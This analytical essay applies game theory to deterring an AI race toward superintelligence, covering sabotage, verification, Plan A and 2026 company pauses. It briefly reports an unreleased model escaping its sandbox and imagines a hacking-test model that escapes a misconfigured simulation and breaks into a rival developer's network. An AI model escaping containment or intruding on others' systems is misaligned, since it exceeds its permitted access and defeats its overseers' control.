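MIRI expects most sabotage to delay a project without ending it. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and could return to an earlier saved version. Physical damage may also be incomplete. The essay cites Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium-enrichment centrifuges but probably affected only 11% of those it could have. In two tabletop exercises about superintelligence, the American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other's projects. The sabotage slowed both sides, but the essay's author had yet to see any attack halt AI development. These exercises are modest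 evidence because they mostly reflect what their designers and players consider plausible.

Dispersal could greatly reduce an attacker's chance of success. Suppose an attacker has a 90% chance of disabling any one site and must disable all of them. Its chance of success is about 73% against three sites and 35% against ten. With d and c at 0.7, p falls from 0.36 with three sites to 0.17 with ten. If the sites had to work together, however, disabling a few might be enough.

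Hendrycks and Khoja reply that protecting an AI project would take a lot of time and effort, putting it at a disadvantage in the race. States could also cut off the supply of advanced chips for months or years. Mueller's account of defence supports part of this. A state must commit most of the resources for protection in advance, and its rival can still attack whatever remains exposed.

The two sides also disagree about what protection would signal. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a rival that hardened its project while refusing talks and ignoring minor sabotage would confirm its belligerent intentions. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND recommends the same kind of protection to keep the peace. He argues that Cold War stability came from each side's ability to retaliate after being attacked, and that MAIM inverts this by basing the system on first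 attacks. Frelinger and Mueller also want a more resilient AI ecosystem.

If sensible governments have defensive reasons to harden their data centres, hardening alone is weak evidence of their intentions. Suppose one government in ten plans to break out, all of those harden their projects, and half of the others do so for ordinary security. A rival that observes hardening should then put the chance of a planned breakout at about 18%. That would justify closer attention, but it is a poor basis for an attack. If the government also refused all talks, that would be stronger evidence of a planned breakout.

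### Progress too fast to answer

Deterrence also works only if rivals have enough time to act between the first signs of a breakout and its completion. Critics of MAIM have suggested that an intelligence recursion might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put the time from recursion to ASI at months to years, which would give rivals plenty of time to disrupt the recursion.

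A longer recursion gives a rival more chances to notice it. Suppose intelligence services have a 20% chance of detecting a recursion in each month it lasts. They would then have a 49% chance of detecting it within three months. If c and e are each 0.7, p is then only 0.24. To deter A, the recursion would have to last eight months, and somewhat longer if B needs time to prepare its attack. If conflict had an even chance of winding down, no length of time would be enough, because p could not rise above 0.49 even if detection were certain. Deterrence would then also require B to become more willing to respond, or better at it.

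Having little time can encourage states to attack early. AI Frontiers describes a spiral in which each side expects the other to strike as soon as it thinks a breakthrough is close. Each then has a reason to strike first, even if it would prefer peace.

Mazarr expects a slower transition, in which superintelligence emerges through many small steps and arrives at different times in different fields. This would give governments longer to react, but it would worsen the problem of red lines because no single step would look decisive. A sudden leap would be easier to recognise as a breakout but harder to stop.

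One remedy is to set red lines earlier in AI development. MIRI suggests limits on making advanced chips or on concentrating them in data centres, which outsiders could monitor more easily, though such limits would delay some benefits of advanced AI. Hendrycks and Khoja also say that better transparency would let states commit to earlier red lines with wider safety margins. They partly agree with MIRI about where the lines should eventually be, but are more confident that deterrence can work in the meantime.

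### Sabotage without a known attacker

Wildeford and Delaney list unclear attribution as a weakness of MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution, because the prospect of losing a project can deter a state whether or not it would learn who was responsible. They are right as far as denial is concerned, because sabotage does the same damage to a training run whoever carries it out.

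Responding anonymously is safer, which should raise c. But Mueller notes that attacks small or subtle enough to conceal may achieve less. If secrecy raised c from 0.7 to 0.9 but lowered e from 0.7 to 0.4, p would fall from 0.34 to 0.25.

Correctly identifying an attacker matters more once the two sides want to stop racing. If Russia secretly sabotaged an American project and the United States blamed China, an agreement between the United States and China could collapse even though both had kept it. China could not end the attacks by promising restraint, because it had not carried them out. Uncertainty about the attacker can therefore affect p and also lower w, the chance of winding down.

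### False alarms

Besides failing to answer a real breakout, a state might punish a rival that has kept to the agreement. In a hypothetical scenario from AI Frontiers, American officials see China stockpiling advanced chips and wrongly conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is preparing a national cloud computing service. They order sabotage, and China retaliates.

False alarms weaken deterrence because they make restraint less rewarding. The following extension of the Winding-Down Game is new here and does not come from Brams and Kilgour. Suppose a side that holds back suffers mistaken retaliation with probability f. It gets r if there is no mistake and an average of wr if there is one, so restraint is now worth r − fr(1 − w). Breaking out is still worth 1 − p(1 − wr). Restraint is at least as good when

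p ≥ (1 − r + fr(1 − w)) / (1 − wr)

The table gives the threshold for r = 0.6.

| Chance of mistaken retaliation, f | No winding down (w = 0) | w = 0.5 | w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| 0.1 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| 0.3 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.88 |

A 10% chance of mistaken retaliation raises the threshold by 0.06 when conflict is final, but by only about 0.02 when w is 0.8. A way out of conflict also benefits a side wrongly retaliated against, so it reduces the effect of errors on deterrence, even though it raises the threshold overall.

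A state might try to improve deterrence by reacting to weaker evidence. Suppose its intelligence service detects 70% of breakouts and raises a false alarm 5% of the time. If c and e are both 0.7, p is 0.34, which is too low. With a lower standard of evidence, the service might detect 95% of breakouts but raise false alarms 40% of the time. p then rises to 0.47, which would be enough when conflict is final if the threshold stayed the same. But f also rises to 0.20, which raises the threshold to 0.52, so A still does better by breaking out. Better evidence would solve the problem, because with 95% detection and only 5% false alarms, p is 0.47 and the threshold is 0.41.

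Even with a service that accurate, half of all alarms would be false if a rival were breaking out in only one year out of 20. Leaders who knew this might hesitate to respond, which would lower c.

AI accidents could produce especially convincing false alarms. Suppose an American company tests a model's hacking skills in what its engineers believe is a closed simulation, but a configuration mistake leaves the model connected to the internet.

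If the model then broke into the network of a Chinese AI developer, the accident could look like an attack by a state. Chinese investigators would find an intrusion by an American system. It would be true that a test had gone wrong, but a government that had ordered the intrusion might give the same explanation.

### Conflict when the signals are noisy

In economic theory, imperfect monitoring can cause conflict even between rational players who know each other's preferences. Wolitzky (2022), in *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining*, studies situations such as a state gradually building military installations on disputed islands. In the model, a claimant takes a share x of something worth 1. The responder sees only a noisy signal of x, then accepts or contests the claim. If the responder accepts, the claimant gets x and the responder gets 1 − x, while a contest leaves both with 0.

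The claimant can take more than the whole, which leaves the responder worse off accepting than fighting. The claimant would do this if the responder always accepted, so the responder must contest some claims. In the equilibrium with the least conflict, the responder contests whenever the signal is above a cutoff, and the claimant takes exactly the whole. A slightly smaller claim would leave both better off if the responder could be sure of it, but the noise in the signal prevents that. Assurances don't help, because a claimant would call its claim modest whatever its size.

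Wolitzky's equilibrium condition gives the following chances of conflict when signal errors are normally distributed. Noise is the standard deviation of the error relative to the total value at stake.

| Noise in the signal | Chance of conflict |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% |
| 0.2 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 30% |
| 1 | 62% |

Deterrence becomes possible when the players meet repeatedly and both see the same signal. The claimant then takes less than the whole, and the responder contests the claim whenever the signal exceeds the cutoff, even though it believes the claimant has shown restraint. The responder has a reason to do so because if it lets such a signal pass, both players treat deterrence as broken, and permanent conflict may follow.

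This arrangement fails if only the responder sees the signal. A responder who expects good behaviour will dismiss an alarming signal as noise to avoid conflict, and the claimant cannot tell that the responder has dismissed it. The claimant therefore has no reason to limit itself. Wolitzky shows that deterrence fails in this way for a large class of strategies, though conflict can still be rare if the players are patient.

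The distinction matters for a regime that relies on espionage, though Wolitzky does not discuss AI. If a spy reports a suspicious training run, the government can ignore the report, and its rival may never know the report existed. Intelligence good enough to detect a breakout might therefore fail to deter one. An inspector's report that went to both governments would be harder to ignore.

Shared signals don't remove the risk of conflict, because the responder still has to act on false alarms. In a version of the model where conflict is permanent once it starts, the chance that it has started approaches 100% over time. If the chance of conflict starting were 5% a year, for example, the chance that it had started within ten years would be about 40%. A way to wind down conflicts would be especially valuable here, because even well-run deterrence would occasionally start one.

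### When does uncertainty deter?

Uncertainty reduced violence in the experiment by Abbink and colleagues but makes conflict more likely in Wolitzky's model. The results seem to differ because the players are uncertain about different things. In the experiment, far fewer players attacked when they could not see each other's weapons. They had a reason to hold back, since they did not know whether an attack would be safe. The responder in Wolitzky's model doesn't know how much the other side has already taken, which can be a reason to fight.

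*An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* finds that doubts about the military balance may lead nuclear rivals to build more weapons and spy more aggressively, but may also make them less willing to strike first. James Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, sees a similar benefit in cyber warfare. A state that suspects its rival has penetrated its military systems can't be confident that a complex operation will work, and if both sides have this worry, it may be a mild force for peace.

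Mazarr and two RAND colleagues were more pessimistic about AI. They expected each side to watch the other's progress with near-paranoid intensity, and warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Sarah Kreps also worries about ambiguity, but argues that rapid development might be safer than prolonged secrecy if rivals can observe it. If they cannot, rapid development would leave them with the same doubts and less time to resolve them.

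Uncertainty about p does not by itself deter a state. If A thinks the probability of retaliation is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9, it makes the same decision as if it were sure of 0.5. But deterrence can fail if A misjudges p. Suppose the true value is 0.5, but A's estimate is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.7. With a threshold of 0.40, A breaks out half the time, even though the true probability is high enough to deter it. A state that relies on an ambiguous threat therefore needs p to be far enough above the threshold to deter a rival that underestimates it.

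A state would be safest if rivals could easily see that it was complying with an agreement but were unsure whether they could defeat its retaliation. This may be difficult with AI, because information about a data centre's location, power supply and workload would help a rival both check compliance and plan an attack.

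## How could states step back without being exploited?

Threats discourage a breakout by punishing it. States can also make a breakout less rewarding or being left behind less harmful, and a weaker threat may then be enough. In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, breaking out alone is worth 1, mutual restraint 0.6, a mutual race 0.3 and being left behind 0. If a race can't be ended once it starts, each state must expect retaliation with a probability of at least 0.57 to be deterred from breaking out. The examples below mostly start from these payoffs, and the calculations were made for this report unless a source is named.

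### Showing that a lead would not be abused

A state that expects its rival to gain a DSA may attack first out of fear. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could reduce that fear by showing that it would not threaten its adversaries' survival even if it became able to. They call this policy "restraint" and its opposite "trampling".

Restraint makes winning less valuable and losing less bad. If it lowers the value of breaking out from 1 to 0.7 and raises the value of being left behind from 0 to 0.4, the retaliation threshold falls from 0.57 to 0.25. But the state left behind now gets more by giving way (0.4) than by racing (0.3), so its threat to race is no longer credible. Restraint may therefore do more to prevent a war than to prevent a race, and Patell and Guest mainly want it to prevent war.

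A promise of restraint is hard to believe because an aggressive government would make the same promise, wait until it was dominant, and then break it. Patell and Guest model this as a game in which the leader sends a costly signal, the rival decides whether to attack, and, if the rival does not attack, the leader decides whether to use its advantage.

Spending money in advance does little to prove that a leader is restrained, because an aggressive leader would pay any amount that a restrained one would. Suppose a preventive war would cost each side 20 and an aggressive leader would gain 50 from dominance. A restrained leader would pay up to 20 to avoid the war. An aggressive one would pay up to 70, because peace also gives it the chance to dominate.

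A penalty that the leader suffers only if it breaks its promise works better. In this example, the penalty must be at least 50. Aggressive and restrained leaders would then make the same promise and keep it, so the rival would not need to know which kind it faced.

Reputation is unlikely to supply a penalty that large. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other states would have little power over a country with a DSA. Patell and Guest think escrow is more promising. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy them. But a dominant United States might take the chips back by force. If it had an even chance of succeeding, the escrow would have to hold chips worth 100 to impose an expected loss of 50. AI could also make the country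 so rich that losing the escrow would hardly matter to it.

Intentions can change as well. An election might replace a restrained government with an aggressive one, or power might change the government already in office. In the model, a rival holds back only if the chance of such a change is no more than what it would lose in a war divided by what it would lose by being trampled. If it would lose 20 in a war and 100 by being trampled, it will tolerate a chance of up to 20%.

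Some measures would give a future leader less control over whether to exploit another state's restraint. Congress could demand more say over first strikes and covert action. AI developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how their models should behave. More speculatively, engineers could build weapons that fire only in response to an attack, or systems that shut down important military assets if their owner strikes first. Patell and Guest cite the "snapback" in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as an example of an automatic penalty. Under it, UN sanctions returned after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted.

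The main technical objection is that nobody can yet make AI systems reliably refuse a type of request, and a rival would struggle to confirm that they did. A restrained system might also help build an unrestrained successor. Patell and Guest reply that restraint doesn't have to provide certainty, because the rival may also doubt that a decisive strategic advantage is possible, or expect to catch up later.

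Given the costs above, if China thought the United States had a 50% chance of gaining a DSA, it would hold back as long as it thought the chance of the United States abusing that advantage was 40% or less. A US promise not to abuse a DSA is therefore a good answer while a DSA looks remote. If China came to think a DSA was 90% likely, it would tolerate only a 22% chance of abuse, so the promise would have to become more convincing as the advantage came closer.

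### What inspectors can check

For an agreement to slow down to work, each side must be able to verify that the other is complying. Hardware is the easiest thing to check, because leading models need huge numbers of specialised chips that only a few factories can make. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would limit the computation used in a training run and verify compliance by tracking chips.

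*AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, contains a detailed proposal called Plan A. Under it, the United States and China would agree to slow AI development so that superintelligence arrived in 2040 instead of 2030. The group presents this as a recommendation, not a forecast.

Under the plan described in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), each country would send auditors to chip factories, trace existing chips through sales records, and move them to data centres that the other country could inspect. The project estimates that the two countries could find 98.5% of existing chips this way. It expects that a secret effort using the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to produce a decisive strategic advantage.

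Inspectors must also learn what the declared chips are doing, preferably without learning how to copy the models. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes one method. The inspector records fingerprints of all data entering and leaving a data centre. These are short codes that would change if the data did. The operator must later show that the work it declared matches the fingerprints. This could expose an undeclared training run inside a known data centre, but not a data centre that the inspector doesn't know about.

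Some chips also fall outside the usual checks. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, covers specialised AI chips and leaves open whether ordinary processors and consumer graphics cards could be used to break them. A model might also behave differently after passing an inspection because, as Patell and Guest note, anyone with a copy of its weights can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse requests.

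How much cheating inspectors must detect depends on how much a state could achieve by cheating unnoticed. In the next table, a state that cheats without being caught either wins the race, worth 1, or ends up no better off than under restraint, worth 0.6. If inspectors catch it, its rival resumes racing and both states get 0.3.

| Chance that undetected cheating wins the race | Detection probability needed |
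|---|---|
| 100% | 57% |
| 50% | 40% |
| 25% | 25% |
| 10% | 12% |

Finding most of the chips makes cheating easier to detect and undetected cheating less useful. If a secret project had so few chips that it would win only one time in ten, a 12% chance of detection would deter cheating. Having few chips would also slow the project, giving inspectors more time to find it.

These figures assume that the rival always responds to cheating. If it responded only half the time, the required probabilities would double, and even perfect detection would not deter a state that was sure to win by cheating.

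The estimate of what a secret project could do is therefore crucial, but *Additional research for Plan A* says that members of the Plan A team had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain. Over time, better hardware and algorithms would also make a small hidden stock of chips more dangerous. Astral Codex Ten accepts that agreements between countries that don't trust each other would become impossible once university-scale hardware could train a dangerous AI. The plan is to use the time before then for safety research rather than rely on verification forever.

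Privacy may be a larger obstacle to monitoring than cost. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, estimates that the initial monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay, objects that the monitoring would give governments physical access to most of what people do with AI. Kokotajlo replied that the likely alternatives would be worse for privacy, because fewer companies would control advanced AI and the public would see less of what they did.

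### Taking small steps together

Two states that are already racing could stop gradually. For instance, they could reduce the largest permitted training run by a tenth at a time, with each state making its next cut only if the other has made the previous one.

Suppose both states start at 0.3, the value of a mutual race, and the whole journey to restraint consists of ten equal steps.

| Effect on a state's payoff | One large step | Each of ten small steps |
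|---|---|---|
| Both step back | +0.30 | +0.03 |
| It races on while the other steps back | +0.70 | +0.07 |
| It steps back while the other races on | −0.30 | −0.03 |
| Smallest penalty that removes the temptation | 0.40 | 0.04 |

With one large step, a state that cheats gains 0.70 instead of 0.30. With ten small steps, if any betrayal ends the process, a state that cheats on the first step gains 0.07 and gives up the 0.30 it would have gained by completing all ten. The state that trusted it loses only 0.03.

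The temptation to cheat returns near the end. With two steps left, cooperation can bring a state only another 0.06, so it does better by cheating. A rival that foresees this may cheat one step earlier, and the same reasoning, repeated, can lead to cheating from the start. A penalty of a little over 0.04 at every step would prevent this. That is a tenth of the penalty needed for one large step. Each state might deposit something of that value with a third party before each step. Without a penalty, the process would need to have no known last step, and the chance of another step would always have to be at least 4/7, as with the GRIM strategy described earlier.

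Steps must also be slow enough for inspectors to keep up. A state that cheated unnoticed for five steps would gain 0.35, more than the 0.30 it would gain by completing the process honestly. Ten monthly steps would therefore be less safe than ten yearly ones.

A stronger objection is that the last increase in capability before a DSA could be worth far more than all the earlier ones, so a deposit that was big enough at first would become too small. States could make the later steps smaller or the deposits larger. Patell and Guest mention increasing the amount in escrow over time for a similar reason. Even so, small steps can't protect a state if its rival can go from parity to dominance between two inspections.

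Under Plan A, the two countries would first pause, then gradually raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities at the same rate and the same time. Kokotajlo expects the work to look less like signing a treaty and more like the wartime alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union, with hundreds of officials in constant contact. The Americans and Soviets managed this despite distrusting each other, and while the Soviets were spying on the American atomic bomb project. But they were fighting a common enemy, and an AI agreement would need the governments to see uncontrolled AI in a similar way.

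### Stopping when level and stopping when behind

Whether a state wants to stop also depends on its position in the race. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, argue that close rivals have the most reason to call a truce. They imagine a ten-mile footrace where the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner with a lead of nine and a half miles might sensibly run, but two runners at the starting line should agree to cancel the race because each has a serious chance of being shot.

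The prisoner's dilemma payoffs illustrate this. Suppose winning a race is worth 1 and losing it 0, but racing lowers each side's payoff by 0.2, perhaps because both cut corners on safety. When the two sides are level, each can expect 0.3 from a race, as before. A truce is worth 0.6 to each.

| Leader's chance of winning | Race is worth to the leader | Race is worth to the laggard | Who prefers a truce to a race? |
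|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.3 | 0.3 | Both |
| 70% | 0.5 | 0.1 | Both |
| 80% | 0.6 | 0 | The laggard; the leader is indifferent |
| 90% | 0.7 | −0.1 | Only the laggard |

Goldstein and Salib consider the objection that an AI race has no fixed finish line and that each increase in a lead may be worth more than the last. They reply that this strengthens their case because, if advantages compound, the state already ahead gains most from racing harder. A state level with its rival gains little from a small lead, because the rival can cancel it by investing more.

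The argument shows why evenly matched rivals should want a truce, but the truce isn't stable, because once both have stopped, either can still raise its payoff from 0.6 to 1 by racing in secret. A state that stops alone also loses more when the race is close. At parity its payoff falls from 0.3 to 0, which fits Amodei's view that neither country would stop if they were neck and neck. The two arguments can both be right, because Goldstein and Salib describe a joint stop, while Amodei describes the fear of stopping alone.

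Goldstein and Salib propose a laboratory that the two countries own and govern equally. If it stayed ahead of every other developer, neither country would need to know everything about the other's companies. But each would still have to be sure that the other wasn't secretly running a better laboratory, so the plan reduces the need for verification but doesn't remove it.

A laggard loses less by stopping. In the table, a state with a 20% chance of winning has an expected payoff of 0 from racing, the same as it gets if it stops alone. With a 10% chance, it does better by stopping even if the leader carries on. Its pause would remove some danger and might show that it was serious about an agreement, but it offers the leader very little. In this example, the laggard can pause without loss only once its chance of winning has fallen to 20%, which is also the point where the leader stops wanting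 a truce.

A laggard may also refuse to see itself as one. Kokotajlo expects the side that is falling behind to want a deal more. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* doubts that China will reason this way, because it may not believe that an American lead of perhaps eight months in AI models would bring dominance. China already leads in making batteries, electric cars and industrial robots. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a laggard sometimes races because taking risks is its only hope of winning. A laggard therefore seems most likely to agree readily to a pause when it thinks both that it will probably lose and that losing would be bearable.

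The leader might be better placed to step back first if its rival depends on copying it. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies and then invite China to match the rules, because Chinese progress largely follows American progress. Suppose the United States leads by eight months, and China would advance at half its present speed without new American models to learn from. An eight-month American pause would then cut the lead to four months. If China could keep up its present speed alone, the same pause would erase the lead.

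### A penalty that destroys both sides' data centres

Plan A's penalty for cheating is called Mutually Assured Compute Destruction. The United States and China would each put the data centres they built under the deal within the other's reach, with China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes a passage in which the United States and Canada would move to seize the Chinese data centres if the deal collapsed, and China would destroy its own equipment to keep it out of American hands. In Mongolia, the roles would be reversed.

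In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, the rival does the destroying. Each country's chips would also need regular "continue" messages from the other country, which could stop sending them. On either account, the two rivals and their hosts impose the penalty, and no neutral court decides when.

The penalty, destroying the new data centres, is supposed to return both countries to roughly where they were before the deal. Under Plan A, the world would keep building chips while holding back better software, so total computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year before the deal could therefore take about two weeks if the deal broke down in 2033,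 and less than a day if it broke down in 2040. Destroying the new data centres lowers the value of a breakout by removing this advantage, which the deal itself created.

Forethought, a research organisation, doubts that the penalty would work. Taking days to detect or destroy the data centres could be too slow, and the cheating country might copy its model elsewhere first. Forethought worries most that the victim would choose not to act. If the United States cheated, China could either keep racing or destroy America's data centres and lose its own. To stop the United States from rebuilding, China would also have to destroy chip factories and much of the new robot industry, and expect the same in return.

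China might have a further reason not to retaliate. Under the plan, its share of the world's computing power would rise from 8% to 20% by 2040, while the American share would fall from 80% to 35%. Forethought notes that the destruction would restore roughly the old ten-to-one ratio in America's favor, because each country would keep a protected reserve based on what it had before the deal. China would therefore lose most of its own gains by punishing the United States.

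This is the same credibility problem as in Chicken, and Forethought suggests a remedy similar to binding oneself in advance. Highly reliable AI systems could destroy the data centres without waiting for a human decision. That would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could then wipe out much of both economies. Forethought leans towards an alternative in which countries stop building new computing capacity and let software improve slowly, so that less would be left for a race to use if the deal broke down. However, better software leaks more easily to secret projects, and the resulting systems might be harder to understand.

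*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that Plan A has much detail on how the countries could destroy each other's data centres but little on how they would settle disputes before that point. In one episode of the scenario, the two presidents argue, bargain and threaten until they agree to ban a new training method. The essay asks whether the plan is "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". It adds that a country less dependent on computing might trigger the destruction for reasons unrelated to AI safety.

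Kokotajlo replied that the project would welcome a better procedure, and that transparency backed by this threat would still be better than the present situation. The second claim is hard to assess without knowing how often the threat would fail. The plan would be more believable with an agreed procedure for small violations that set penalties short of destruction, because governments would be more willing to impose those penalties.

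Supporters of Plan A put the chance that it or something like it will be adopted at 5–20%. Even if it is adopted, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe.

*What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence*, a talk about a treaty to ban large-scale training, describes an international body that would monitor AI development and enforce the ban. The talk considers measures against violators, including sanctions and the destruction of infrastructure. Sanctions are easier than destruction to reverse after a mistake, but a state close to a decisive strategic advantage might endure them.

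### What the United States and China have agreed

The governments' agreements are much more modest. In September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from the two governments, except that the American one uses the term "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two leaders also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

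An incident channel doesn't limit what either country may build, so it has no penalty. It could still help prevent mistaken retaliation or end a clash. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* cites the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who thinks a hotline could help after an intrusion by out-of-control AI agents, the kind of false alarm described earlier. The two governments could use it to talk, but they would have no way to prove what they said. Its usefulness will also depend on what counts as an incident and who answers the call.

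After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The understanding includes no penalty, and Bessent said that cooperation would not stop either country from seeking a technological advantage.

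A broader agreement would face resistance in Washington. VOA reports that Trump has declared US opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, quoted in The Straits Times, considers an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Chan also thought Trump's confidence in the American lead made it easier for him to approve talks. This only partly fits the parity argument, since a leader confident enough to talk may still see little reason to stop racing.

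On 23 November, days after the summit, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. Those countries would have to negotiate any penalties for breaking the rules. If the United States and China let independent inspectors in, the inspectors could at least give both countries the same evidence, which, based on Wolitzky's model, seems important for deterrence.

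## Do these models apply to rival AI companies?

A state may sabotage a rival's AI project, but a company that did so would be committing a crime. If one company breaks out of a shared slowdown, the others' main lawful response is to compete harder by training faster, releasing sooner or dropping a safeguard. *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (Chivers, 2025) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. OpenAI may not have been responding to any particular rival, but a company under pressure can easily make that kind of cut.

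### A believable threat that may not deter

With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs, a threat to race is both credible and capable, but those payoffs assume that the rival catches up completely. A company that breaks out first may keep some of its new customers and part of its technical lead.

Suppose A breaks out and B's response recovers a share h of what B lost and removes the same share of A's gain. The response also makes an AI disaster more likely, which lowers each company's payoff by x. A then gets 1 − 0.4h − x and B gets 0.6h − x. The earlier payoffs of 0.3 each for a mutual race correspond to h = 1 and x = 0.3.

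| Share of lost ground B recovers, h | Added danger x must exceed this to deter A | B responds only if x is below this |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 75% | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.60 |

If B recovers half its lost ground and the added danger lowers each company's payoff by 0.1, B gets 0.2 by responding and 0 by giving way. B will certainly respond, but A still gets 0.7, so A breaks out anyway. If B can recover less than 40% of its lost ground, no level of danger makes the threat both credible and capable.

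Unless B can catch up completely, its threat works only because it makes AI more dangerous. That danger also affects the public and companies that kept their word. A company that thinks the risks of AI are small will assign x a low value, so this threat is weakest against the least cautious companies.

### The pauses of 2026

AI company employees have described much the same trap. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that more than 1,200 of them signed a petition for an international framework that could slow AI development. The signatories said that "intense competitive pressure" kept any company from slowing down alone.

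Even so, two companies paused some of their work on their own, starting with OpenAI. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company had paused its frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a closed test environment. OpenAI later described a pause in September that came "at a real competitive cost", according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). An accident prompted OpenAI to stop, and it did not wait for a rival to do the same. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with competitors.

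Anthropic's original proposal, in June, was for a globally coordinated way to pause. The company said that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is", a remark that resurfaced in commentary on Amodei's September essay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, calls the June position "a pledge that never has to be kept", since some rival will always refuse. If five rivals each had an independent 80% chance of agreeing, the chance that all five would agree is only about a third. But making the pledge conditional on every rival agreeing protects the company that makes it from being exploited.

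The delay that Anthropic announced in November has no such condition. The company moved pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. The Associated Press reports that it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety progress by then. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on more capable ones, although safety research can go ahead. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei describes these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. Anthropic is therefore free to drop them if no other company follows.

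The delay is a small first step. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. The 14-day wait could matter more if Anthropic kept to it while AI was taking over AI research. In that case, the model predicts that full automation of that research would come about two weeks later.

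Lifland's estimate is compatible with Amodei's view that the delay is substantial, since a company that releases a model late can lose customers even if the technology hardly slows. But a delay that seriously harms the company for little benefit to the world is a poor example for rivals to follow.

Outsiders can't easily judge the cost to Anthropic. The Associated Press reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the stock that day. Tech Trenches also notes that Anthropic had released new models earlier in November, and that nobody outside the company saw the original training date or will see training begin.

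One partial check is an October filing, made before Anthropic listed its shares, in which the company told investors it had delayed pretraining by more than a month. As Tech Trenches acknowledges, a false statement there would carry legal risk. That makes the delay more believable, but it doesn't let rivals confirm when the delay ends.

### How rivals responded

No rival appears to have matched Anthropic's delay by early December. *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), published on the partisan site Freedom Bunker, contrasts the delay with Google's release of four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Those releases show that Google was still moving quickly, but they came before Anthropic's announcement, so they were not a response to it.

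Companies have copied one another on other measures. Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and that OpenAI then promised the same. Neither has given quite the access it promised, partly because both have trade secrets to protect.

Amodei calls this kind of imitation a "race to the top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies often become interested in the practice. This imitation works by rewarding caution, without threats. If caution attracted enough staff and customers to raise the payoff for stopping alone from 0 to more than 0.3, a company would prefer to stop even while its rival raced, so its own threat to race would no longer be credible.

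Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is also racing towards superintelligence, which encourages others to do the same. A company can set a good example on evaluators and still speed up the race.

### Limits based on perplexity

On the day Anthropic announced its delay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, used OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* to propose limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Companies would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They proposed measuring AI's ability by perplexity, alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better.

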